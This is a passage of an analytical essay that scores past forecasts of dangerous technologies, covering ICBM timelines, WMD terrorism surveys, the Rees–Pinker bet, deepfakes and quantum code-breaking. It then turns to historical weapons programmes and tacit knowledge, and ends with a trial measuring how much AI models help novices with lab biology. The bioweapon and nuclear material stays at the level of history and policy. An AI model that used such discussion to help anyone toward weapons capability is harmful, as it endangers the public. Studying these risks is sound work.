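The 2017 test leaves it unclear when North Korea had a usable weapon. The missile flew steeply upwards and came down in the Sea of Japan, so the test did not show that a warhead would survive re-entry on a normal path to the United States. In 1994, U.S. intelligence agencies had expected North Korea to reach intercontinental range with the Taepo Dong-2 in the mid- to late 1990s. When they graded themselves in 1999, they chose the arrival date most generous to their forecast. They counted the failed 1998 launch as confirming the timing, although it used a different rocket. No ICBM from any of the three countries has caused harm.

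### A clock that nobody can see

The commission forecast that a country would fly its first ICBM within five years of deciding to build one. When July 2003 passed without a flight, either the forecast was wrong or the country had not yet decided in July 1998. Because the decision is secret, a defender of the forecast can say that the country has not yet decided, however many years pass without a missile.

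North Korea's eventual success in building an ICBM, in 2017, doesn't show whether the forecast was right either. If Kim Jong Un ordered the missile when he took power in December 2011, it took about five and a half years, close to the commission's figure. It took 23 years counting from 1994, when American agencies believed the effort was under way. A defender of the forecast could subtract the years after September 1999 in which North Korea suspended long-range tests. Refuting the forecast would require proof that a country made a firm decision to build an ICBM and then needed more than five years of sustained, well-funded work with foreign help.

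The absence of a missile is still some evidence. Suppose a reader in 1998 thought it equally likely that the five-year rule was right or wrong. If it is right, a country that has decided always flies an ICBM within five years, and if it is wrong, no country does it that quickly. The effect of seeing no flight by 2003 then depends on how sure the reader was that the country had already decided:

| Chance that the country had decided by 1998 | Confidence in the rule after no flight by 2003 |
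|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

Anyone who treated the warning as urgent in 1998 was assuming that a government had probably already decided to build a missile, and should have lost most of their confidence in the five-year rule by 2003. If they kept that confidence because no government had decided, they should not have found the warning so urgent. Planners needed to know the chance that a government had decided, multiplied by the chance that it would then succeed within five years, but the commission published neither probability.

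Conditional forecasts work better when the starting event is visible. In February 2001, the State Department's intelligence bureau testified that only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with new long-range missiles that decade, and only if it ended its moratorium on tests. It did so in plain view in July 2006. The National Foreign Intelligence Board's *Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2002), a fuller summary of the 2001 estimate, contains similar forecasts for an Iraq freed from UN restrictions: it could launch a Taepo Dong-2 within a year or two of buying one, or test an ICBM about five years after buying the engines. Spies are more likely to detect a purchase than a decision. Iraq bought neither the missile nor the engines, so these forecasts can't be judged right or wrong.

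### Iran in 2026

The same problem has returned with Iran. In February 2026, President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon reach" the United States. Sources told Al-Monitor (2026) that American intelligence did not support this. In a 2025 assessment that still stood, the Defense Intelligence Agency had said that Iran could take until 2035 to turn its satellite launchers into a "militarily viable" ICBM. The Washington Times (2026) describes the agency's projection as 60 Iranian ICBMs by 2035, up from none, but the text it quotes applies only "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". Readers could read the same assessment as giving a latest date, a firm prediction or a conditional forecast.

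The ten-year horizon is twice the commission's, although Iran has since launched satellites on its own rockets. But it is for a militarily viable missile, which is a higher standard than a first flight. In March, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard (2026) repeated both the 2035 date and the condition in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*. She said the agencies would update the assessment once they knew the full effect of recent strikes on Iran's missile factories.

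There are more signs of intent now than in 1998. Iran reportedly fired two missiles in March towards Diego Garcia, an island base about 4,000 km away, though one failed and American forces intercepted the other. In June, 85 Iranian officials signed a letter that analysts at the Institute for the Study of War read as a call for missiles able to reach the United States. A former Israeli security adviser quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development* dismissed the letter as propaganda but agreed that Iran had long wanted such missiles.

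In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had dropped its 2,000 km limit on missile range, according to International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026). If that announcement reflected a decision to build an ICBM, the commission's rule implies a first flight by about the end of 2031. But the Guard named no new range and gave no evidence of longer-range weapons. The rule also requires a well-developed missile industry, which Iran may no longer have after the strikes.

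## Dated public warnings about six technologies

Most public warnings about dangerous technologies come from scientists, campaigners and politicians who have less information than the missile commission, which could read secret intelligence. Many of the dates they gave have passed. The ten forecasts below all appeared before anyone knew the outcome, gave a date or a number of years, and concerned something whose components already existed or were spreading. They are also famous and therefore easy to find, so the share that came true is not a base rate. Two fit the topic only loosely, because the Lugar survey collected experts' probabilities without asking for their reasons, and the report on converging technologies is mostly about benefits.

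Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the earliest of these warnings in *Wired* in April 2000. Two years later, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the report of an American government workshop. Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave dates for molecular manufacturing that appear in The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003).

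Three of the sources concern terrorism or biological disaster. Senator Richard Lugar's *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) gives experts' estimates of the risk of several kinds of attack. *World at Risk* (2008) contains a forecast by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, a panel set up by Congress. In *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021), the astronomer Martin Rees describes his bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker about a biological disaster.

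The other three are about information technology: the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the cryptographer Michele Mosca's 2015 odds on quantum code-breaking, and a bet about deepfakes that *IEEE Spectrum* reported in June 2018.

| Source | Date | Components named | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Position in late 2026 | Rung scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
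| Joy | 2000 | Molecular electronics | 2020 | No assembler | No assembler | Integrated system |
| Roco and Bainbridge | 2002 | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing, cognitive science | 2012 to 2022 | Mixed | Mixed | Usable capability |
| Phoenix | 2003 | Nanoscale tools and techniques | 2033, possibly 2013 | Nothing by 2013 | Open | Integrated system |
| Lugar, attacks | 2005 | Weapons and materials in many countries | 2010 and 2015 | No such attack | None known | Harm event |
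| Lugar, new nuclear powers | 2005 | Black-market nuclear technology | 2010, 2015 and 2025 | One, fewer than expected | One | Integrated system |
| Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism | 2008 | Biotechnology, poorly secured pathogens and nuclear materials | End of 2013 | No mass-casualty attack | None known | Harm event |
| Rees | 2002, bet in 2017 | Widespread biotechnology skills | End of 2020 | Unsettled | Lost under an agreed rule, but the facts are disputed | Harm event |
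| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | Artificial intelligence | "Years, not decades" | Right | In use, to a disputed extent | Integrated system |
| Mosca | 2015 | Quantum bits and error correction | 2026 (1 in 7) and 2031 (1 in 2) | No public break so far | Open | Usable capability |
| Deepfake bet, "yes" side | 2018 | Face-swapping software | End of 2018 | No | Arguably happened in 2024 | Harm event |

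### Converging technologies

Roco and Bainbridge's contributors listed about twenty gadgets, medical advances, military systems and social improvements that the merging of four fields could bring within 10 to 20 years. Some of the list describes 2022 well, when ordinary people wore sensors that tracked their health, phones translated between languages, and armies relied on armed drones.

Other expectations were far from being met twenty years later. The workshop's participants had imagined fast connections between brains and machines that would transform factory work and control cars, but brain implants were still experimental devices for small numbers of patients. Nobody was profiting from the resources of the Moon or asteroids either.

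A percentage score would mean little because the participants presented their list as possibilities, and many items, such as a healthier and more stress-resistant human body, are too broad to score. Still, the items that arrived mostly needed better electronics and software, while the clearest failures needed surgery or rockets. Albright found the same gap in a larger collection, as did Kott and Perconti. The successes also owed little to the merging of the four fields. A fitness watch, for example, needs cheap sensors and a good battery but hardly any cognitive science.

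### Molecular manufacturing

Joy's essay was about the combined danger of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that these technologies would let individuals do damage that had once required a state, because using them took knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers, tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. It had not come by 2020, so his forecast was too early.

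Phoenix was more careful about dates. In 2003 he wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years because it would be so useful and was getting easier to develop. He gave ten years only as a possibility, so the fact that it had not arrived by 2013 does not make him wrong. His thirty-year forecast remains open until August 2033.

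The years without an assembler still tell us something. Suppose "very little doubt" meant 95%, and suppose the chance of a breakthrough was the same every year. The yearly rate r then satisfies

1 − e^(−30r) = 0.95

which gives r ≈ 0.10. On this model there was only about a 10% chance of getting to the end of 2026 without molecular manufacturing, and the chance that it arrives by the 2033 deadline has fallen from 95% to about 49%. Phoenix could reply that he expected development to get easier, which would put more of the probability in the later years. The evidence against him is weaker in that case, but he would then have had less reason to mention ten years.

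Whether the components exist depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy distinguishes atomically precise manufacturing, meaning programmable construction of objects large enough to see, from the rest of the field. Carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and microscopes that can image single atoms are all nanotechnology, but none provides this kind of manufacturing. Someone who counted them as early versions of an assembler would have seen steady progress for decades, even though there was no progress toward a crude working assembler.

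In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix (2005) argued that any of several different pathways might lead to molecular manufacturing. But the pathways shared an obstacle, since each had to produce a machine that places molecules accurately, quickly and in huge numbers. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had received an earlier version of the paper, concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform.

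Mainstream forecasts of the period were harder to prove wrong. According to Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*, the field would expand "after 2015-2020" to include networks of molecules that work as separate devices. This forecast gives an earliest date for the technology but no latest date.

### The Lugar survey

Lugar sent his survey to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. He had helped create the programme that paid to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. He wanted the survey to draw attention to the need for more of this work, but warned that it was not a scientific poll. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that most documents that cite the survey ignore this warning.

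The experts gave probabilities for four kinds of attack. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The biological and chemical questions covered only major terrorist attacks with "numerous fatalities", and the radiological question covered only a dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city.

| Attack | Average for five years | Average for ten years | Brier score of the ten-year average |
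|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 29.2% | 0.09 |
| Biological | 19.7% | 32.6% | 0.11 |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 30.5% | 0.09 |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 39.8% | 0.16 |

None of these attacks happened by 2015, and Booker and colleagues had found none by 2024. The Syrian government's sarin attack in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, but the question was about terrorists. The scores in the table are better than those from always answering 50%, but worse than those from always answering "no". They also make the group look better than it was, because averaging hides the extreme answers. Four experts were certain that a nuclear attack would come within ten years, and each of them scored 1, the worst possible score.

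The experts' predictions were probably poor, as Booker and colleagues say, but the absence of attacks before 2015 is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Lugar thought the answers implied a combined risk of as much as 70% over ten years, and even a 70% risk leaves a 30% chance of no attack. Booker and colleagues reach a harsher result partly because they apply the five-year estimates to later periods, which the survey had not asked about.

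Their analysis of the answers is more worrying. About 12% of the attack estimates fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Many experts apparently just wrote 50%, perhaps to mean that they did not know. The kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest came from differences that the survey did not record. Lugar did not ask for reasons, so nobody can now tell which experts were reasoning from components and which from terrorists' intentions.

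The survey's other dated forecast did worse. On average, the experts expected 1.8 new nuclear-armed countries within five years, 4.0 within ten and 7.5 within twenty. Only North Korea has become nuclear-armed since, with its first test in 2006. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, three expected fewer than two new nuclear powers, so at most three were right. During the Cold War, American intelligence had also often overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons.

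### "More likely than not" by the end of 2013

*World at Risk* opens with its best-known forecast, that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commissioners thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Part of their reasoning was a convergence argument that the global spread of biotechnology had made pathogens and the means to misuse them more available, while many laboratories were poorly secured.

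The deadline passed without an attack of the kind they feared. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, so their Brier score is above 0.25. But the forecast depends on two phrases that news reports often left out or took for granted.

One unclear term is "weapon of mass destruction". The commissioners decided to consider only nuclear and biological weapons, because those could kill the most people. But one of them, Henry Sokolski, said in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast rested on a government estimate in which the attack might be a single letter that killed "one or several people". On that reading, whether the forecast came true is almost a matter of judgment. In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, and nobody died. The same month, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon,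 and prosecutors charged the survivor with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law also applies that term to ordinary bombs.

Bob Graham, the commission's chairman, argued that even an attack by letter should count, because the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. This is a good reason to prepare for small attacks, but it doesn't make the forecast correct, because readers who saw the words "mass destruction" reasonably expected something larger.

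The other phrase is the condition about decisive action, which the Arms Control Association left out when it quoted the forecast. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast with the condition attached in its January 2010 report card. The commissioners did not say what level of action would have been enough, so their condition is as hard to check as the missile commission's. A defender could argue that governments did act and so prevented the attack, but the report card gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. With four years left, the commissioners plainly did not think that the world had done what they asked.

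This forecast and the Lugar estimates both concern harmful events, which depend on intent as well as capability. The spread of biotechnology mainly affects capability, and it may not be enough to provide even that, since well-funded biological programmes have failed because they lacked practical skill.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees began writing about biological risks in 2002. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 going to charity, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

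The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both Rees and Pinker, described Rees's reasoning. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and he doubted that any regulation would stop all of them. He worried as much about "individual weirdos" as about organised groups, and he also counted accidents. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. He also thought that any extreme and specific event that had never happened before was unlikely.

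Covid then killed far more than a million people. Both men agreed that a natural pandemic would not count, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus came from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, possibly after scientists there had altered it. In the first week of 2021 most experts thought it had come from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence. By June they suspected that they might never get it, because of the scientific uncertainty and the Chinese authorities' secrecy.

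In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a substitute test for their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that COVID-19 more likely than not originated in a laboratory. The wording came from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question resolved "No", so Pinker won.

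This settled the bet but left the underlying question open. In December 2024, Ridley checked the eleven agencies and found that most had no stated view and little reason to form one, and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of two such statements at 1%. Pinker put the chance that the actual origin was a laboratory leak at 60%. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither man had expected events to be so ambiguous, that their original bet was too vague to settle, and that winning it would not resolve the scientific question.

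Later assessments of COVID-19's origin differ. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. According to Fortune (2025), the agency based this on a new analysis of existing intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that they can't be certain without information they have requested.

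We can still score a forecast whose outcome is uncertain, by averaging the scores it would get under each answer. Take one forecaster who gave Rees's event a 90% chance and another who gave it 10%:

| Chance that Covid came from a laboratory | Expected Brier score of the 90% forecast | Expected Brier score of the 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.49 |

On Pinker's own estimate, someone who agreed with Rees would have the better expected score. If the advisory group's reading of the evidence implies a probability nearer 20%, Pinker's side did much better. The bet therefore counts as neither a hit nor a miss. If a laboratory accident did cause the pandemic, Rees was right because his prediction covered accidents as well as terrorism. Pinker's argument that there are few would-be killers doesn't apply to accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

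### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They wrote that AI had reached a point where deploying them would be "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". More than 34,000 people have since signed. The letter, which The Conversation printed in full, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet set criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and drones for which humans choose all the targets.

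"Years, not decades" is a loose phrase, but surely anything within ten years fits it. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in 2020. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said a human operator had to approve each attack.

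The war in Ukraine has supplied better evidence of feasibility. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones had carried out a few strikes without human control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. Much of the autonomy in that war is more limited. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. Drones used this way fall outside the letter's definition, but outsiders can rarely tell from the wreckage which mode a drone was in.

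These reports come from combatants and manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate or deny. But the letter's forecast was right, because it predicted only that deployment would be feasible, and by 2025 that was no longer in serious doubt.

The letter's prediction was also fairly safe. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects, already selected and attacked targets without a human decision. Under the first sentence of the letter's definition, autonomous weapons had existed for about twenty years. Recognising a person or a truck is harder than detecting a radar signal, but the researchers were predicting an improvement to a working system, in a part of AI that was improving every year.

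### Deepfakes

The bettors of 2018 set themselves a much shorter deadline. They wagered cocktails on whether, by the end of the year, someone would make a deepfake video of a political candidate that got more than two million views before people exposed it. Face-swapping software was already free online and the American midterm elections were five months away, but no such video appeared.

On 31 December 2018, as the deadline expired, Gabon's government released a video of the president, who had been ill abroad. Some of his opponents called it a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Analysts found no proof that the video was fake, so suspicion alone had done some of the damage that people feared from deepfakes.

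At a congressional hearing in June 2019, Representative Adam Schiff and expert witnesses warned that deepfakes might pollute the 2020 election or tip the result. Deepfakes played almost no part in that election. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy, and it got more than 100 million views. Its creator had labelled it a parody but Musk's post did not, so a strict judge might not count it. If it counts, the forecast was too early by about five and a half years, or eleven times its six-month horizon.

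In the campaign for the 2026 midterms, official party organisations made such videos themselves. In October 2025 the Republican committee for Senate elections posted a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer speaking words that the real Schumer had given to a reporter, with a small label marking it as AI. By then, convincing fakes of politicians were cheap to make and in ordinary use. It is much harder to determine whether any fake has changed the result of an American election, because voters see thousands of other messages too.

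The components had improved about as fast as the people who bet "yes" expected. They seem to have overlooked that people making political fakes in 2018 had easier options, including misleading captions and crudely edited real footage.

### Quantum code-breaking

Most encryption on the internet relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. In *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2015), Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that RSA-2048, a standard form of public-key encryption, would be broken by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031.

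No one had publicly done it by early December 2026. If the year ends that way, Mosca's first forecast will score (1/7)² ≈ 0.02, which is very good. It would be wrong to list it among the failed alarms, since he thought the break was unlikely by then. The result also affects his second forecast. By his own odds, the chance of a break by 2031, given none by 2026, is

(1/2 − 1/7) / (6/7) = 5/12 ≈ 42%

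so without any other news he should now be slightly less worried than he was in 2015.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million quantum bits (qubits) running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. The largest quantum processors then had little more than a thousand, and a code-breaking machine would also have to correct errors continuously for days. Still, better algorithms had brought such a machine much closer without any improvement in hardware, and a forecast based only on the number of qubits would have missed this.

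Other specialists have tended to expect a longer wait. In the 2024 edition of a survey that Mosca helps to run for the Global Risk Institute, experts' answers implied a 19% to 34% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 in a day would exist within ten years. That range is lower than Mosca's original odds for an earlier date, though the experts answered before Gidney's 2025 result.

Mosca wanted to show when organisations should start to prepare, and a modest probability that the encryption will be broken can be enough reason to start. An attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them later, so the owner is already late if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break it. In 2015, a hospital that needed eight years to change its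 systems and had to protect records for ten would have been too late for a break in 2031, because it needed 18 years and had 16.

### Ten forecasts counted

One of the ten forecasts, the letter on autonomous weapons, was right, and the converging-technologies list was mixed. Four predicted things that had not happened by the forecast date: Joy's assemblers, the Lugar experts' new nuclear powers, the 2013 attack and the deepfake scandal. Only the deepfake scandal has arguably happened since. Rees lost his bet, but the bet's rule could not settle what had actually happened. The Lugar experts' attack probabilities look too high, although the absence of attacks cannot prove it. The forecasts by Phoenix and Mosca are still open.

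In every case at least some of the components existed when the forecaster wrote, so their existence can't explain why some forecasts did better than others. The stage a forecast concerned, from feasibility to harm, matters more. Four of the forecasts concerned harm events, and none of them clearly came true on time. The one clear success was a forecast that a system would be feasible, which could come true without anyone using the system.

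The warnings also differ in whether a cruder version of the complete technology already worked. Drones could already attack radars by themselves in 2015, and armed drones and wearable heart monitors existed in 2002. No crude assembler existed in 2000 or 2003. Deepfakes are the exception, because the software worked in 2018 but the scandal still took years to arrive. A working predecessor seems much more useful for predicting the capability than for predicting the harm.

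The successes were also mostly in electronics and software. There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Autonomous weapons had a working predecessor and depended largely on software, and the forecast about them concerned feasibility and set a generous deadline. Any one of these factors might be enough to explain why the forecast came true.

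## Experiments and histories in which people had the components

In a few experiments and histories, someone had some or all of the components, and we can see how far they got. These cases help show what held a capability back. We can't learn that from the record of public warnings, because nobody was watching the people who might have built the capability.

### A bomb design from open sources

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one without using any secret information. The study became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' name for whichever country would get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published newly declassified records of the experiment, the physicists could use published literature and unclassified computer support.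 They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression gave them a hint.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. A third physicist joined in 1965 and one of the original two left in 1966. The remaining pair finished their report that December and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the one at Hiroshima.

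Nobody built the bomb, so this verdict was an expert judgment about a paper design. Two reviewers at the laboratory disagreed with some of the physicists' calculations, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, but government censors have removed so much of their critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that secrecy was no longer protecting the basic design by the mid-1960s. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, the physicists knew that a bomb could work, and they had twenty more years of published physics to read. Three years may overstate how long they needed, since they chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. The reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might choose differently.

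However, the three physicists were unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested they could not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

The experiment tested only one component, knowledge. The physicists did not have to raise money, obtain nuclear material, run a factory or hide any of this from foreign spies. Their report assumed a production complex, and estimated that the plant for making the nuclear material would cost about $60 million in 1960s prices and employ several hundred people. The experiment therefore did not fully test its conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Most capable countries never built a bomb, which is what we would expect if design knowledge was seldom the obstacle.

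### A small plant from commercial equipment

At the end of the 1990s, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran a test called Project Bacchus. Its team bought commercial equipment and used it to build a small plant in Nevada that could produce biological agents, though it made only harmless bacteria. The agency wanted to know whether intelligence agencies could detect any signs of a cheap, secret programme with no links to the drug industry. Such a programme might lack the traditional signs, such as military laboratories or unusually large vaccine production.

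The public learned of this kind of work in September 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that secret American projects had imitated the main steps a government or terrorist group might take to stockpile biological weapons. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) describes the concern that the projects broke the treaty that bans biological weapons and allows only defensive work.

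Bacchus showed that a competent team could buy what it needed for a small plant on the open market. It did not show that an untrained group could do the same, because the government chose and paid the people who built the plant. They also did not have to turn the product into a weapon. Together, the two American experiments give only limited support to a convergence argument. One found that the knowledge was available and the other that the equipment was, but different people did them on different weapons, and neither group had to go from an idea to a usable capability.

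### A cult with money and a virologist

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make and use biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories, a trained virologist and years with little police interference, but the programme failed. Rosenau (2001) considers this evidence that a deadly biological attack may be far harder to carry out than governments had sometimes suggested.

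The cult's chemical programme did better. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The same leaders ran both programmes with the same money and the same wish to kill, so their intent can't explain why one worked and the other did not.

According to NTI, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult based on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row. He attributes much of the difference to practical skill. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

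According to Fox News, the same study found that the cult succeeded with sarin because it persisted through a long series of blunders, and warned that even groups that look marginal can succeed with persistence and luck. Police raided the cult after the subway attack, so nobody knows whether its biological programme would have succeeded with another five years.

Even the sarin attack fell well short of what the cult had planned. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says the cult had not worked out how and where to release the sarin. It had made the chemical but could use it only poorly, and many people survived as a result.

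### A superpower that could not copy its own work

Aum's scientists were amateurs at weapons work, but the Soviet Union also struggled, even with thousands of professionals, state money and a complete set of instructions. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received detailed protocols and samples but took five years to achieve production.

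The staff at Stepnogorsk could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new plant then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that another plant also needed its designers on site before it could produce a smallpox weapon.

This is about as direct a test of the convergence premise as history offers. The recipients had the instructions, the starting material, a factory and trained staff, and they knew that the product worked because colleagues had already made it. A forecaster who listed those components and predicted production within a year would have been four years too early. But the plant did succeed in the end, so missing skill delayed the Soviet programme without stopping it. (A small secret group can't usually call in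 the original designers for help.)

### What the instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is what was missing in both histories. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning laboratory biology to learning plumbing or surgery. People watch someone who can do it, try it themselves, fail many times under supervision, and eventually teach the next person.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme needs this knowledge at three levels. Individuals have personal skills, some so automatic that they don't know they are using them. Teams have knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have working habits that help people learn from one another or prevent them from doing so. Secret programmes are especially bad at this kind of learning because they keep people apart to avoid detection.

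Scaling up production adds to the difficulty, because a method that works in a small batch may fail in a large one. Each later stage needs different expertise and is another point at which the product can spoil. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly criticises current threat assessments for examining only the first stage, the design of an agent, and assuming that the rest will follow.

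Her account would explain why so many forecasts based on components were too early. But it relies heavily on evidence from secret weapons programmes, where working conditions were poor for reasons that have little to do with biology. A well-run team working openly might find the same steps much easier, as the team in Nevada apparently did.

### Skill that people can buy

The standard reply is that technology keeps replacing skill with products. A step that once took a year to learn becomes a kit, then a mail-order service, then a machine. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* accepts that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs, but it finds that people who work in the field are less alarmed than participants in the public debate.

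Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have made this prediction about every major innovation since the 1980s, and that the main obstacles have remained. She is right about the history, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction is wrong this time. Individual steps can become easier for forty years with little visible effect, because the hardest remaining step still determines when the technology arrives. Once that step becomes easier too, the effect can be large.

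Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a more specific objection. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics, and think that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
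| Running a documented procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are estimates by experienced scientists, not measurements. To support the first two rows, Jia and colleagues point out that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter a genetic engineering competition every year.

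The two sides agree that learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes years. The Soviet plant spent three years on what Jia and colleagues would call this kind of adjustment. The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous outcome requires that expertise. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about complete weapons programmes, which need much more. Someone could accept both accounts and conclude that small-scale harm is closer than a weapon of the Soviet kind.

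### 153 novices in a laboratory

AI models have made this dispute more urgent because they can answer questions that beginners once needed a mentor to answer. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test. According to METR (2026), nobody knew whether a novice could apply such answers in the laboratory.

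The best evidence so far comes from an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a tool improves people's performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

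The participants had five tasks, which imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

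The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
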